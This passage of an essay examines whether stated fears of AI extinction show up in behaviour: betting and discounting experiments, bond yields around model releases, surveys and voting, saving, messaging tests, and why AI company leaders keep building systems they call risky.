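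If so, the followers were doing more than repeating their preacher. They gave up a good chance of real money in private, where they had little to gain from looking devout. But their choice doesn't quite isolate how strongly they believed him. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people may want faith for its own sake, as in Pascal's wager, where the reward makes believing in God worthwhile even if God probably does not exist. A follower with some doubts might refuse the later money because accepting it would feel like a betrayal or might lose him his place among the saved.

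The main obstacle to researchers doing the same with AI is that hardly anyone expects it to cause a catastrophe on a particular day. Even Bloom's professor, who was 99% sure of extinction within about ten years, should put the chance of it in the next four weeks at only 3.5% if the danger is constant. He should therefore prefer $104 in four weeks to $100 today, as almost anyone would.

Impatience becomes a problem again with longer delays. People who discount the future by 33% a year, the average in the experiments that Growiec and Prettner cite, would want about $1,700 in ten years instead of $100 today. A credence like Ruth's should raise that amount by only about 12%, which would be very hard to detect among people whose patience varies so much. The method could work for people who are nearly sure of extinction by a definite date a few years away, if a trusted third party held the money,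 but there may not be many such people.

### Betting through the stock market

A pessimist can take up Cowen's challenge at any time by trading in a market, without having to find someone to bet against. The blog Strange Loop Canon gives two common replies. One is that people worried about AI did act on their beliefs, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and got rich. The other is that an AI catastrophe is the kind of unforeseeable event that markets will never price sensibly.

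The first reply is a good answer to anyone who doubted that these people really expected AI to become powerful. It does not show that they expect it to be dangerous, since an optimist would have bought the same shares. It also shows why shorting is a bad bet for many pessimists. If AI companies become extremely profitable on the way to building something that kills everyone, their shares will rise until shortly before the end. A person who sold them short would lose money for years, and any gain would come too late to use.

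Shorting makes more sense for someone who expects a visible disaster first, such as an AI-assisted attack that frightens investors but leaves most people alive. Cowen can fairly ask such a person why they have not bet on it. But they would also need to predict when the disaster will happen and whether governments would respond by restricting AI companies or by giving them larger contracts, so they could be quite sure that AI is dangerous without knowing which shares to sell.

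The second reply is less persuasive. Investors do price rare events they understand poorly, such as wars and pandemics, and people who state a P(doom) have already claimed to know something about the probability. A better reason why market prices might not reflect the risk of extinction is that no trader could collect a profit from having foreseen it.

### What interest rates could reveal

Interest rates should be an exception, because they depend on how much people want to save, and people can decide whether to save before the catastrophe happens. If many people expected extinction or explosive growth soon, and so had less reason to save, fewer of them would want to lend and more would want to borrow, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online essay before they developed it into an academic paper, and Cowen's blog brought it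 to a wider audience in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). They start from the Ramsey rule, the relation behind the earlier formula for saving:

r = ρ + σg

Here g is expected growth, ρ includes the chance of death as well as impatience, and σ is the earlier γ.

Long-term real interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their paper. The American 30-year rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%, and in 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues conclude that investors are either right to think transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or badly wrong. By transformative AI they mean AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. If investors are wrong, traders could make at least $1 trillion in the market for American government bonds alone.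 Someone who believes investors are wrong can bet that rates will rise, or borrow cheaply now and give the money to AI safety research.

The argument is strongest against the idea that investors think a catastrophe is both likely and near. If everyone thought there was a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, the formula would add about 7 percentage points to real rates, which have never exceeded 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues use. If everyone agreed with Ruth, it would add only about 1.1 points. The American 30-year rate rose by more than that between March and December 2022, while the central bank was fighting inflation, so we could not tell from interest rates whether investors shared Ruth's view.

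Low rates also cannot show that worried people are insincere, because worried people have little influence on rates. Chow and colleagues say that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors' views weighted by wealth. A few thousand alarmed engineers hardly affect that average, and neither do millions of alarmed people with no savings. If rates are low because most wealthy investors are unconcerned, those investors either don't expect extinction soon or haven't thought about it.

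We also can't assume that a few well-informed investors would correct the price. They could bet on higher rates by selling long-term bonds short, but they would profit only if other investors became worried while there was still time to collect. This makes mispricing more plausible for extinction than for fast growth, because investors would still be alive to use their gains from fast growth.

Economists also disagree about whether AI-driven growth would raise interest rates at all. If people become less certain about their future income, they may save more, which lowers rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth mainly brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as cures for ageing, people might save their money until those goods exist.

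Interest rates also depend on how the gains from AI are distributed. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares grows from 6% to over 20%. In an earlier Maresca model, people compete for wealth before such AI arrives, which raises one-year rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Since one economist can get both results from assumptions that look reasonable, low rates are weak evidence that investors expect little from AI.

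Central bankers face a milder version of the same difficulty, even though they are not discussing extinction. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate at the Federal Reserve over how AI will affect the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would neither overheat the economy nor hold it back. Some policymakers think faster productivity growth will raise it. Others, including the current chair, Kevin Warsh, think AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates for some time.

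### Bond yields around new models

Researchers can look at how interest rates change when people learn something new about AI, which avoids arguments over the level of rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) did this in *Pricing Transformative AI* for models released in 2023 and 2024. The interest-rate argument implies that government bond yields should have risen if the new models made investors expect transformative AI sooner. Yields instead fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points.

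The July 2026 revision, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models. Yields fell by more than 0.1 points on average for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi compared these changes with yield movements around thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, changes as large as the real ones would arise by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release. In a 30-day window, the chance was 13%, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

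They also separated the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, where the corrected chance of a false alarm was under 1% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one. There was no statistically clear change around the rest. The pattern held up in several checks, including controls for other economic news and the removal of any single release. These checks make the pattern harder to dismiss as coincidence, although 30 dates is a small sample and many of the windows overlap.

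It is much less clear what the investors were thinking. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. The extreme outcome could be extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs savings. Bond prices cannot show which outcome investors had in mind, because savings would be useless in both cases.

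The second explanation would mean that impressive new models reassured investors about extinction or made them give up hope of limitless wealth, which is hard to believe as a full account. Thirty falls of about 0.1 percentage points add up to roughly 3 points. Unless the effects wore off, investors must therefore have begun in late 2022 with a yearly probability of extinction or limitless wealth of at least 3%, or about 45% over twenty years. The 30-year real interest rate at the time was only 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi also give evidence against this explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability alone should not change their relative price. For longer-term bonds, that relative price did move around the releases, though the result was only marginally statistically significant.

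Other explanations don't require investors to become more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extinction. The gains from AI may go mainly to people who own shares, so the households that buy safe bonds expect less. Wealthy people may save much of their gains, which would push up bond prices. Or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which of these is right. They conclude that investors as a group take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. That is plausible, but the last two explanations would apply equally well to an AI boom that nobody thought dangerous.

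The direction of the effect may also depend on which models researchers include. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run. These movements may partly cancel out over time. If they do, long-term interest rates could look ordinary even though investors were paying close attention to AI, and the low rates that Chow and colleagues pointed to would be weaker evidence of what investors expect.

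## How much of the worry reported in surveys shows up in what people do?

Market prices mostly reflect the views of people with money to invest, while surveys can count everyone equally. Surveys seem to show a lot of worry about AI, though how much depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. The worry is harder to see in how people vote, save or use AI.

### Open and closed questions

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities polled Americans on the statement, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, according to its follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Respondents chose from answers the pollsters had written. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over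 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that existential risk came up in only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers the team sorted by topic.

The two surveys questioned different people in different years, but the form of the question probably explains much of the difference in their results. No topic came up often in the London survey. Malicious use, the most common, appeared in 10.6% of answers, job losses in 7.1% and bias in 4.5%. The 3.4% figure for existential risk doesn't show that hardly any AI researchers believe in it, since the same reading of the bias figure would mean that hardly any believe AI systems can be biased.

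Asking people what worries them most reveals their top worry, but not how likely they think it is. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put a 5% probability on human-level AI leading to outcomes such as extinction. If everyone in the London survey agreed with that figure, they could all still name misinformation, which is already happening, and the team would have recorded no concern about extinction. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% might name extinction because nothing else would be as bad, while Ruth, who puts it at 20%, might well name deepfakes.

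The share of answers counted as existential risk also depends on how the team sorted them. Karanam has separate headings for fears about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer under safety was that artificial general intelligence is approaching and "we are not ready". All these headings together, including existential risk, cover at most 12% of answers, and probably fewer, since some answers fell under more than one.

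The survey does support the narrower conclusion that extinction is not the first thing most AI researchers think of when asked about their worries. This is relevant to the gap between what people conclude on reflection and what they feel. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance of happening but never thinks about it otherwise would be in much the same position as Ruth. We can't tell how many such researchers there are, because Karanam's team asked about worries, not probabilities.

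Agreement with the 2023 statement doesn't measure how likely people think extinction from AI is either. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could agree, since a 1% chance of everyone dying is worth a good deal of effort to remove. Many of those who disagreed did not deny the danger. Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers, and 31.2% disagreed with the statement. Of these, 36% said other problems mattered more, often climate change, 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet. Smaller groups thought AI would stay under human control (8.8%) or was incapable of doing harm (5%), for instance because it has no emotions.

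Only about 7% of the whole sample said outright that AI would not cause extinction. Adding everyone who described AI as controllable, harmless, lacking a body or science fiction brings the figure to at most 13%. Many of the others, including one who wrote "It's not nuclear war bad", objected mainly to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

These answers date from 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. One respondent felt safe because Apple's voice assistant Siri could not reliably take down a text message. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people thought the weakness of AI at the time was reason enough not to worry about it yet. Those people may think differently today, even if only their opinion of what AI can do has changed.

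### Reading about extinction

When people name only their greatest worry, more of them can choose extinction only if fewer choose something else. Some critics think public attention works the same way, so warnings about extinction distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines presenting AI as an existential threat, each followed by a few opening lines. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

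The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second, which used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which could easily be chance after correcting for the number of tests. There was little sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18. In the second, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten, but this was on the edge of statistical significance and did not recur in the third.

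The experiments also show that a question's wording can easily obscure what people think. In the first one, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this might mix up an outcome's probability with its severity, so they later asked about the two separately. Participants then rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms but about equal in impact. Anyone picturing the end of humanity would presumably have rated its impact higher. Either a ten-point scale leaves too little room at the top, or many participants gave a number without imagining what it referred to.

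People answered right after reading, so the effect may have worn off within days. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they judge the distraction claim on ratings alone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that their result is evidence against distraction in individual readers, but notes that talk of extinction could still divert funding or regulators' attention. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a similar design with AI experts, who read different warnings about the technology.

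### Worried voters

American polls from the autumn of 2026 show widespread concern about AI. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that 64% of adults hold that view, and that about eight in ten say it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In late September, 71% said they preferred candidates who support stricter rules for AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).

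AI looks less important when pollsters ask about it alongside other issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters call AI very important to their vote in the November congressional elections, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranks eleventh of sixteen issues, just ahead of climate and the environment. Even fewer voters name AI when they have to raise an issue themselves. An earlier Pew survey, conducted in July according to Butler's *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (2026), asked what people most wanted candidates to discuss. According to NDTV's *US Midterms*, 29% of voters named an economic concern and government ethics came second with 9%, so at most 9% can have named AI.

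Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, found that only 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters. If staff believe this, politicians have little reason to fear losing their seats over AI, whatever voters say when pollsters ask about it.

Voters who rank AI low may still be as worried as they say, because a vote is a choice between candidates. AP reports that few Americans think either main party is better at handling AI. Someone who is terrified of AI but sees no difference between the candidates on it should vote on something else. In the terms of Ruth's decision about her job, e, the chance of making a difference, is close to zero, so p hardly matters. A Minnesota truck driver told AP that he feared losing his job to self-driving lorries, and mentioned the killer robots of the film *Terminator*.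 He said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

Voters are more definite about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI systems run on. Pew Research Center found that 61% dislike political leaders who support building one nearby, and only 8% like such leaders. Among Republican voters, who are less likely to call AI very important, the figures are 44% and 14%. Voters may be more definite because a data centre is built in a particular place and a local politician can often help to stop it. This opposition is poor evidence of fear of extinction, though, since people may object to the noise, the view or the effect on their electricity bills.

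Writing to a representative or joining a protest would be better evidence of conviction than answering a pollster, because it takes more effort. There seem to be no good counts of how many worried people have done either, though a handful went on hunger strike in 2025.

### Using a tool one fears

People who worry about AI do seem to use it less. Statec, Luxembourg's statistics office, found in a 2025 survey that 74% of the most concerned people said they did not use AI, compared with 32% of the most optimistic, according to the news outlet Paperjam. Attitudes and behaviour match more closely here than we might have expected from the research on diet and exercise. But the direction of cause is unclear, since some people may avoid AI because they fear it, while others may fear it less once they have used it. Statec also found that people in the occupations most exposed to AI often view it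 most favourably.

About a quarter of the most concerned people in Luxembourg used AI anyway. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) sorted about 10,000 survey respondents in five countries by their attitudes and found a similar group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites". These people use AI avidly and are more willing than most to let it manage their finances, but they are acutely worried about their jobs. They also protest more often than their compatriots, though not necessarily about AI. Their worry and their use of AI are consistent, because someone who thinks AI will soon be able to replace her has a strong reason to learn to use it.

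A person can also consistently use AI while fearing that it will end humanity, though this is less obvious. Suppose Ruth pays £20 a month for a chatbot from a company with sales of £20 billion a year. If she cancels, the company loses about one part in 80 million of its revenue. The risk she fears barely changes, and she loses a useful tool. Cancelling would make more sense as part of an organised boycott. She might also think it is wrong to pay for something dangerous, however little difference her money makes, as some vegetarians think about meat. If she holds that view and pays anyway, she is being inconsistent, like the ethicists who condemned eating meat but still ate it.

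The privacy paradox, in which people say they worry about online privacy but are careless with their data, is an unfair comparison for people who worry about AI and still use it. Someone who is careless with her own data is the person most likely to suffer for it, so her carelessness is some evidence that she doesn't mind much. Using a chatbot is weaker evidence of indifference, because any danger it adds falls on the whole world and one user could reduce that danger only by a minute amount. A closer parallel to the privacy paradox would be a person who says that AI systems cannot be trusted and then gives one her passwords and access to her bank account.

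### Saving against unemployment

Fear of losing a job to AI should affect behaviour more than fear of extinction does, because a worker acting alone can do more about it. In *Threats of AI?*, Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi surveyed workers in Luxembourg about the risks they expected from AI and other advanced technology, and about their contributions to voluntary pension plans.

Comparing worried workers with the rest could be misleading. Cautious people may both worry more and save more, even if the worry has no effect on their saving. Badly paid people may worry more and have less to save. Lee and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, which change how much risk a worker perceives but have no other connection with how much she saves. In an invented example, a radio series on automation reaches some districts and not others because of where the transmitter stands. If workers within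 range score two points higher on worry and save €10 a month more, then each point of worry adds €5 a month of saving. The calculation fails if the districts within range are also richer, and researchers can rarely rule out every such connection.

With this method, Lee and colleagues found that perceiving more technological risk led workers to put more into voluntary pensions, mainly among the kinds of workers who usually have less stable jobs. Similarly, the University of Copenhagen's *Expecting to Lose Your Job Makes You Save More* (2025) reports that people who think they are likely to become unemployed for any reason save more and are more likely to take out unemployment insurance.

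American workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, after allowing for income, earlier saving and other differences. This estimate comes from the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, which draws on surveys from December 2024 and December 2025. In 2025, 21% of all workers expected to save a smaller share. The Boston Fed economists suggest that the worried workers may already have been short of money, or expected to be soon.

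The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The Boston economists asked people what they expected to do, while Lee and colleagues measured pension contributions. The Boston economists also define saving as money that people neither spend nor invest, so a worried American who moved money from a savings account into a pension fund could count as saving less. The Luxembourg study is the better evidence that fear of AI can change behaviour, because its method accounts more directly for differences between worried people and others. But it covers only one small, rich country, and a fear that has little to do with extinction.

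Anyone who studies the fear of extinction in the same way will have to measure the two fears separately, because they affect saving in opposite directions. Researchers who asked only how worried people were about AI might find no link with saving, even if everyone in the sample acted on their fears.

### Whether extinction is the wrong message

Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to press for rules that would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, but they argue that warning people about extinction is a bad way to motivate them. They say people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They therefore want campaigners to talk about jobs and children, and then use the resulting pressure to win measures such as safety testing and independent audits, which would also help against larger dangers.

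Their main evidence is a test of 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

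This method ranks messages against each other, so one must come last even if all of them are effective. If a message about jobs would lead six people in a hundred to write to their representative and one about extinction would lead five, the extinction message would rank lower despite working nearly as well. The respondents also only judged which messages would move them. They did not write to anyone, and people often fail to do even what they firmly intend.

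Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a single message, about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Writing better messages about extinction might therefore help a campaigner more than switching to another theme. Trippenbach's focus groups also give reason to doubt that a highly ranked theme will lead to political action. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected this danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That fits a survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries, described in the University of Oxford's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain*.

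Google searches provide only suggestive evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the 2023 statement but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with a surge of interest in AI and suicide after news coverage of a sixteen-year-old's death. This supports the claim that people respond to harms they can picture happening in their own families. But many people search for something because it is in the news, and, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, a burst of searches does not predict lasting political activity.

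They also acknowledge that nobody has tested their psychological explanations on AI directly. Hoes and Gilardi's results count somewhat against the explanation about death. If most people defended themselves against warnings of extinction by dismissing them, the headlines should have lowered ratings or left them unchanged, but ratings rose slightly. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a different experiment, in which Americans who read about rapid progress in AI hardly changed the policies they wanted. This gives some support to the view that argument alone does not mobilise people.

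The contrast between jobs and loss of control looks smaller in a poll AP reported in 2026. Americans were about as likely to want the government to keep AI under human control as to want it to protect workers. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call both important, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose. Opinion may also have changed in the year between the two surveys.

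Extinction may be the strongest message for a few people even if it is the weakest for the average person. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people already working on AI safety were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and they regard this group as unusual. But protest movements often start with unusual people. A campaign that needs a million voters to care a little should probably talk about jobs and children, while one that needs a thousand people to change careers might do better with extinction. Researchers could test this by sending people different messages at random and counting how many write to their representatives or attend a meeting.

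## Why do people build systems that they say could end humanity?

A truck driver told AP that he had no way to control AI, and he was probably right. The people who run AI companies do have some control, and several have said that what they are building could be catastrophic for humanity. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, written by a philosophy teacher, says that when students grasp the argument for the risk, many first ask why we are still building this.

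### What the leaders said and did

An interviewer asked Shane Legg in 2011, a year after he helped found DeepMind, how likely humanity was to die out within a year of AI roughly matching people. He answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December he co-founded OpenAI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. Anthropic was then selling its chatbot Claude and had just agreed to take up to $4 billion from Amazon. Elon Musk had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In June 2025 he said it was happening whether he took part or not, and he would rather be a participant than a spectator. His company xAI released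 a new model the next month.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, which quotes all four men, is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in that book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they had reason to choose alarming remarks. The four men also made different claims. Legg was talking about a time after human-level AI arrives, Amodei's figure includes disasters that most people would survive, and Altman gave no probability. None of them said that his company's next product would end the world, so selling a chatbot did not contradict their statements.

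The gap between what AI leaders said and what their companies did persisted as AI became more capable. In January 2026 Amodei warned in a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. In a passage Lockwood quotes, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. Four weeks later Anthropic weakened its promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. On 29 July Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Five weeks later OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

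Yudkowsky and Soares compare these leaders with structural engineers, who generally aim to keep the chance that a bridge seriously fails in fifty years below 1 in 100,000. Even the lower end of Amodei's range is ten thousand times that limit. The comparison fairly describes how unusual the AI industry is. But an engineer who refuses to build a dangerous bridge usually prevents it from being built, while an AI company that refuses to build a dangerous model may only leave the work to someone else.

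### The belief that someone less careful would build it anyway

Ruth might defend her job by saying her employer is more careful than its rivals. To see when this makes sense, suppose her employer and one rival are the only companies able to build superhuman AI. Her employer's leaders score the future at 100 if humanity survives and 0 if it does not. They estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe if only their company continues and a 30% chance if only the rival does. If both continue, they estimate 25%, because haste makes both companies less careful but the more careful one might still finish first. In the last column, the winner also gains 20 points for profit and power if humanity survives, and each company is equally likely to win if both continue.

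| | Chance of catastrophe | Score without a prize | Score with a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 2% | 98 | 98 |
| Only Ruth's employer continues | 10% | 90 | 108 |
| Only the rival continues | 30% | 70 | 70 |
| Both continue | 25% | 75 | 82.5 |

Without a prize, Ruth's employer should stop if it expects the rival to stop, and continue if it expects the rival to continue. If the rival's leaders see their own choice the same way, both companies may continue and score 75 when they could have scored 98. They could avoid this by convincing each other that they would stop. With a prize, each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would still prefer a joint stop. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would gain by breaking a promise to stop, so they would need inspections and penalties to enforce it.

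The weak point is the 30% risk assigned to the rival. Each company thinks the other is less careful, and they can't both be right. If the rival working alone would also create a risk of 10%, Ruth's employer would score 90 by stopping alone and only 82.5 by racing. Racing against such a rival would make sense only if the prize were worth more than 40 points. A leader who uses this defence therefore needs good evidence that his company is safer, especially since most people find that easy to believe about their own company.

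The economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a fuller model in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety. Once the market is large enough, companies race even though achieving general AI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more companies makes matters worse, because each then devotes more of its share to speed.

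Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to a translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must develop the technology first. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger. This is one man's impression, but he had worked at both companies and was not trying to flatter either.

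Musk's version of the argument assumes less. In that interview, he said that AI would arrive with or without him, but did not claim that his company would be safer than the others. He added that even if it turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Ruth could likewise stay in her job because resigning would hardly change the risk, but that doesn't show that her work makes anyone safer.

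If AI company leaders build these systems only because others would, they should want a joint stop and use money and political influence to get one. They should also slow down when they are far enough ahead to do so safely. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that most of them pass this test. AI researchers now often say that China would otherwise build such systems first, but the founders of OpenAI did not give that reason in 2015. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that someone who feared both that outcome and human extinction would at least raise the idea of a treaty. Their complaint was reasonable when they made it in 2025, but in 2026 the heads of several companies started to ask for international cooperation.

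### The judgement that the benefits are worth the risk

A leader with no rivals might still go ahead, because AI could make people much richer and healthier. Amodei seemed to have a similar view in 2023, when he said his estimate left a 75% to 90% chance of everything going fine. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for such benefits.

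In his main model, AI either kills everyone as soon as people adopt it, with probability δ, or raises the growth of living standards from 2% a year to 10%. Adopting it is worthwhile if δ is below

δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁

where U₀ is humanity's total future welfare without AI and U₁ is its welfare if AI goes well. The answer depends heavily on γ, which again measures how quickly extra money loses value.

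Jones values a year of an average American's life at about six times what that person spends in a year. With γ = 2, this makes welfare in any year 7 − 1/c, where c is spending relative to today's. Welfare is 6 now and can never reach 7, however rich people become. Total welfare over all future years, discounted by 2% a year to allow for impatience, births and deaths, is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. The cut-off is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The table shows how it changes with γ and with what AI delivers.

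| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited wealth at once | Unlimited wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is close to 1, each doubling of income adds about as much welfare as the last, so very fast growth is worth a large risk. When γ is 2 or 3, extra income soon adds almost no welfare, and even unlimited wealth would not justify a 10% risk. Extra years of life do not lose their value in the way that extra money does, and halving the death rate in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

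Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is therefore far too high if AI brings only prosperity and γ is 2 or more, but acceptable if AI also doubles life expectancy. He does expect large medical gains, and suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that people might live to about 150. On these assumptions, he could believe his own figure and still sincerely think it right to build the technology.

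Small changes in the risk can also reverse the answer. In a simpler version of the model, people choose how long to use an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. With γ at 1, they should use it for forty years and accept a one in three chance of extinction over that time. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not use it at all. Nobody can measure the real risk precisely enough to tell these two cases apart, and Jones stresses that he made both figures up.

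The model also compares AI now with no AI ever, while most people calling for a slowdown want AI later. Jones notes that waiting may be best if it lowers the risk. By his equations, with γ at 2 and the death rate halved, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts a 15% risk to less than about 14.6%. The benefits of AI may justify building it eventually, but they are a poor reason to hurry if a year of safety research lowers the risk by even that much. Jones also counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that should accept less risk than the table allows.

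*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that the decision may fall to a few people with unusually low risk aversion (γ) rather than to society as a whole, which could explain why they accept odds that most people would refuse. Wealth alone would not have this effect, because in Jones's model rich people have less to gain from growth and should be more cautious than the poor. A few people also value the outcomes differently. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if AI replaced humanity. Someone who thinks it would not be bad can build these systems without acting against their own views.

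If this is why leaders build these systems, they should continue even without competitors and be able to name a level of risk at which they would stop. They should also spend heavily to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the same economist calculates that, at the values American officials place on a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person. A leader who thinks the risk is 10% but spends only a small part of the budget on safety is not following this reasoning, unless they think more safety research would achieve very little.

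### Warnings as advertising

Many people suspect that AI companies warn of catastrophe to make their products sound powerful, or to win regulations that would hurt their competitors. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "reads as a positioning statement". In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha calls this a familiar charge and rejects it, arguing that Amodei feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming.

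The warnings do not seem to be mainly advertising. If they were, we would expect companies to warn more in public than in private, and more as they had more to sell. Coxon, quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear privately. Altman's warnings were starkest in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell. By late 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge success, he told an interviewer that he did not think we would all go extinct. The heads of Nvidia and Meta have mostly dismissed such fears, although they would gain at least as much from making AI sound powerful.

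The warnings may have been aimed at donors instead of customers. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that talk of the end of the world helped some founders raise tens of millions of dollars in 2015 from people who were sincerely worried about it. This would explain why the warnings came early, but Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as a guess about other people's motives.

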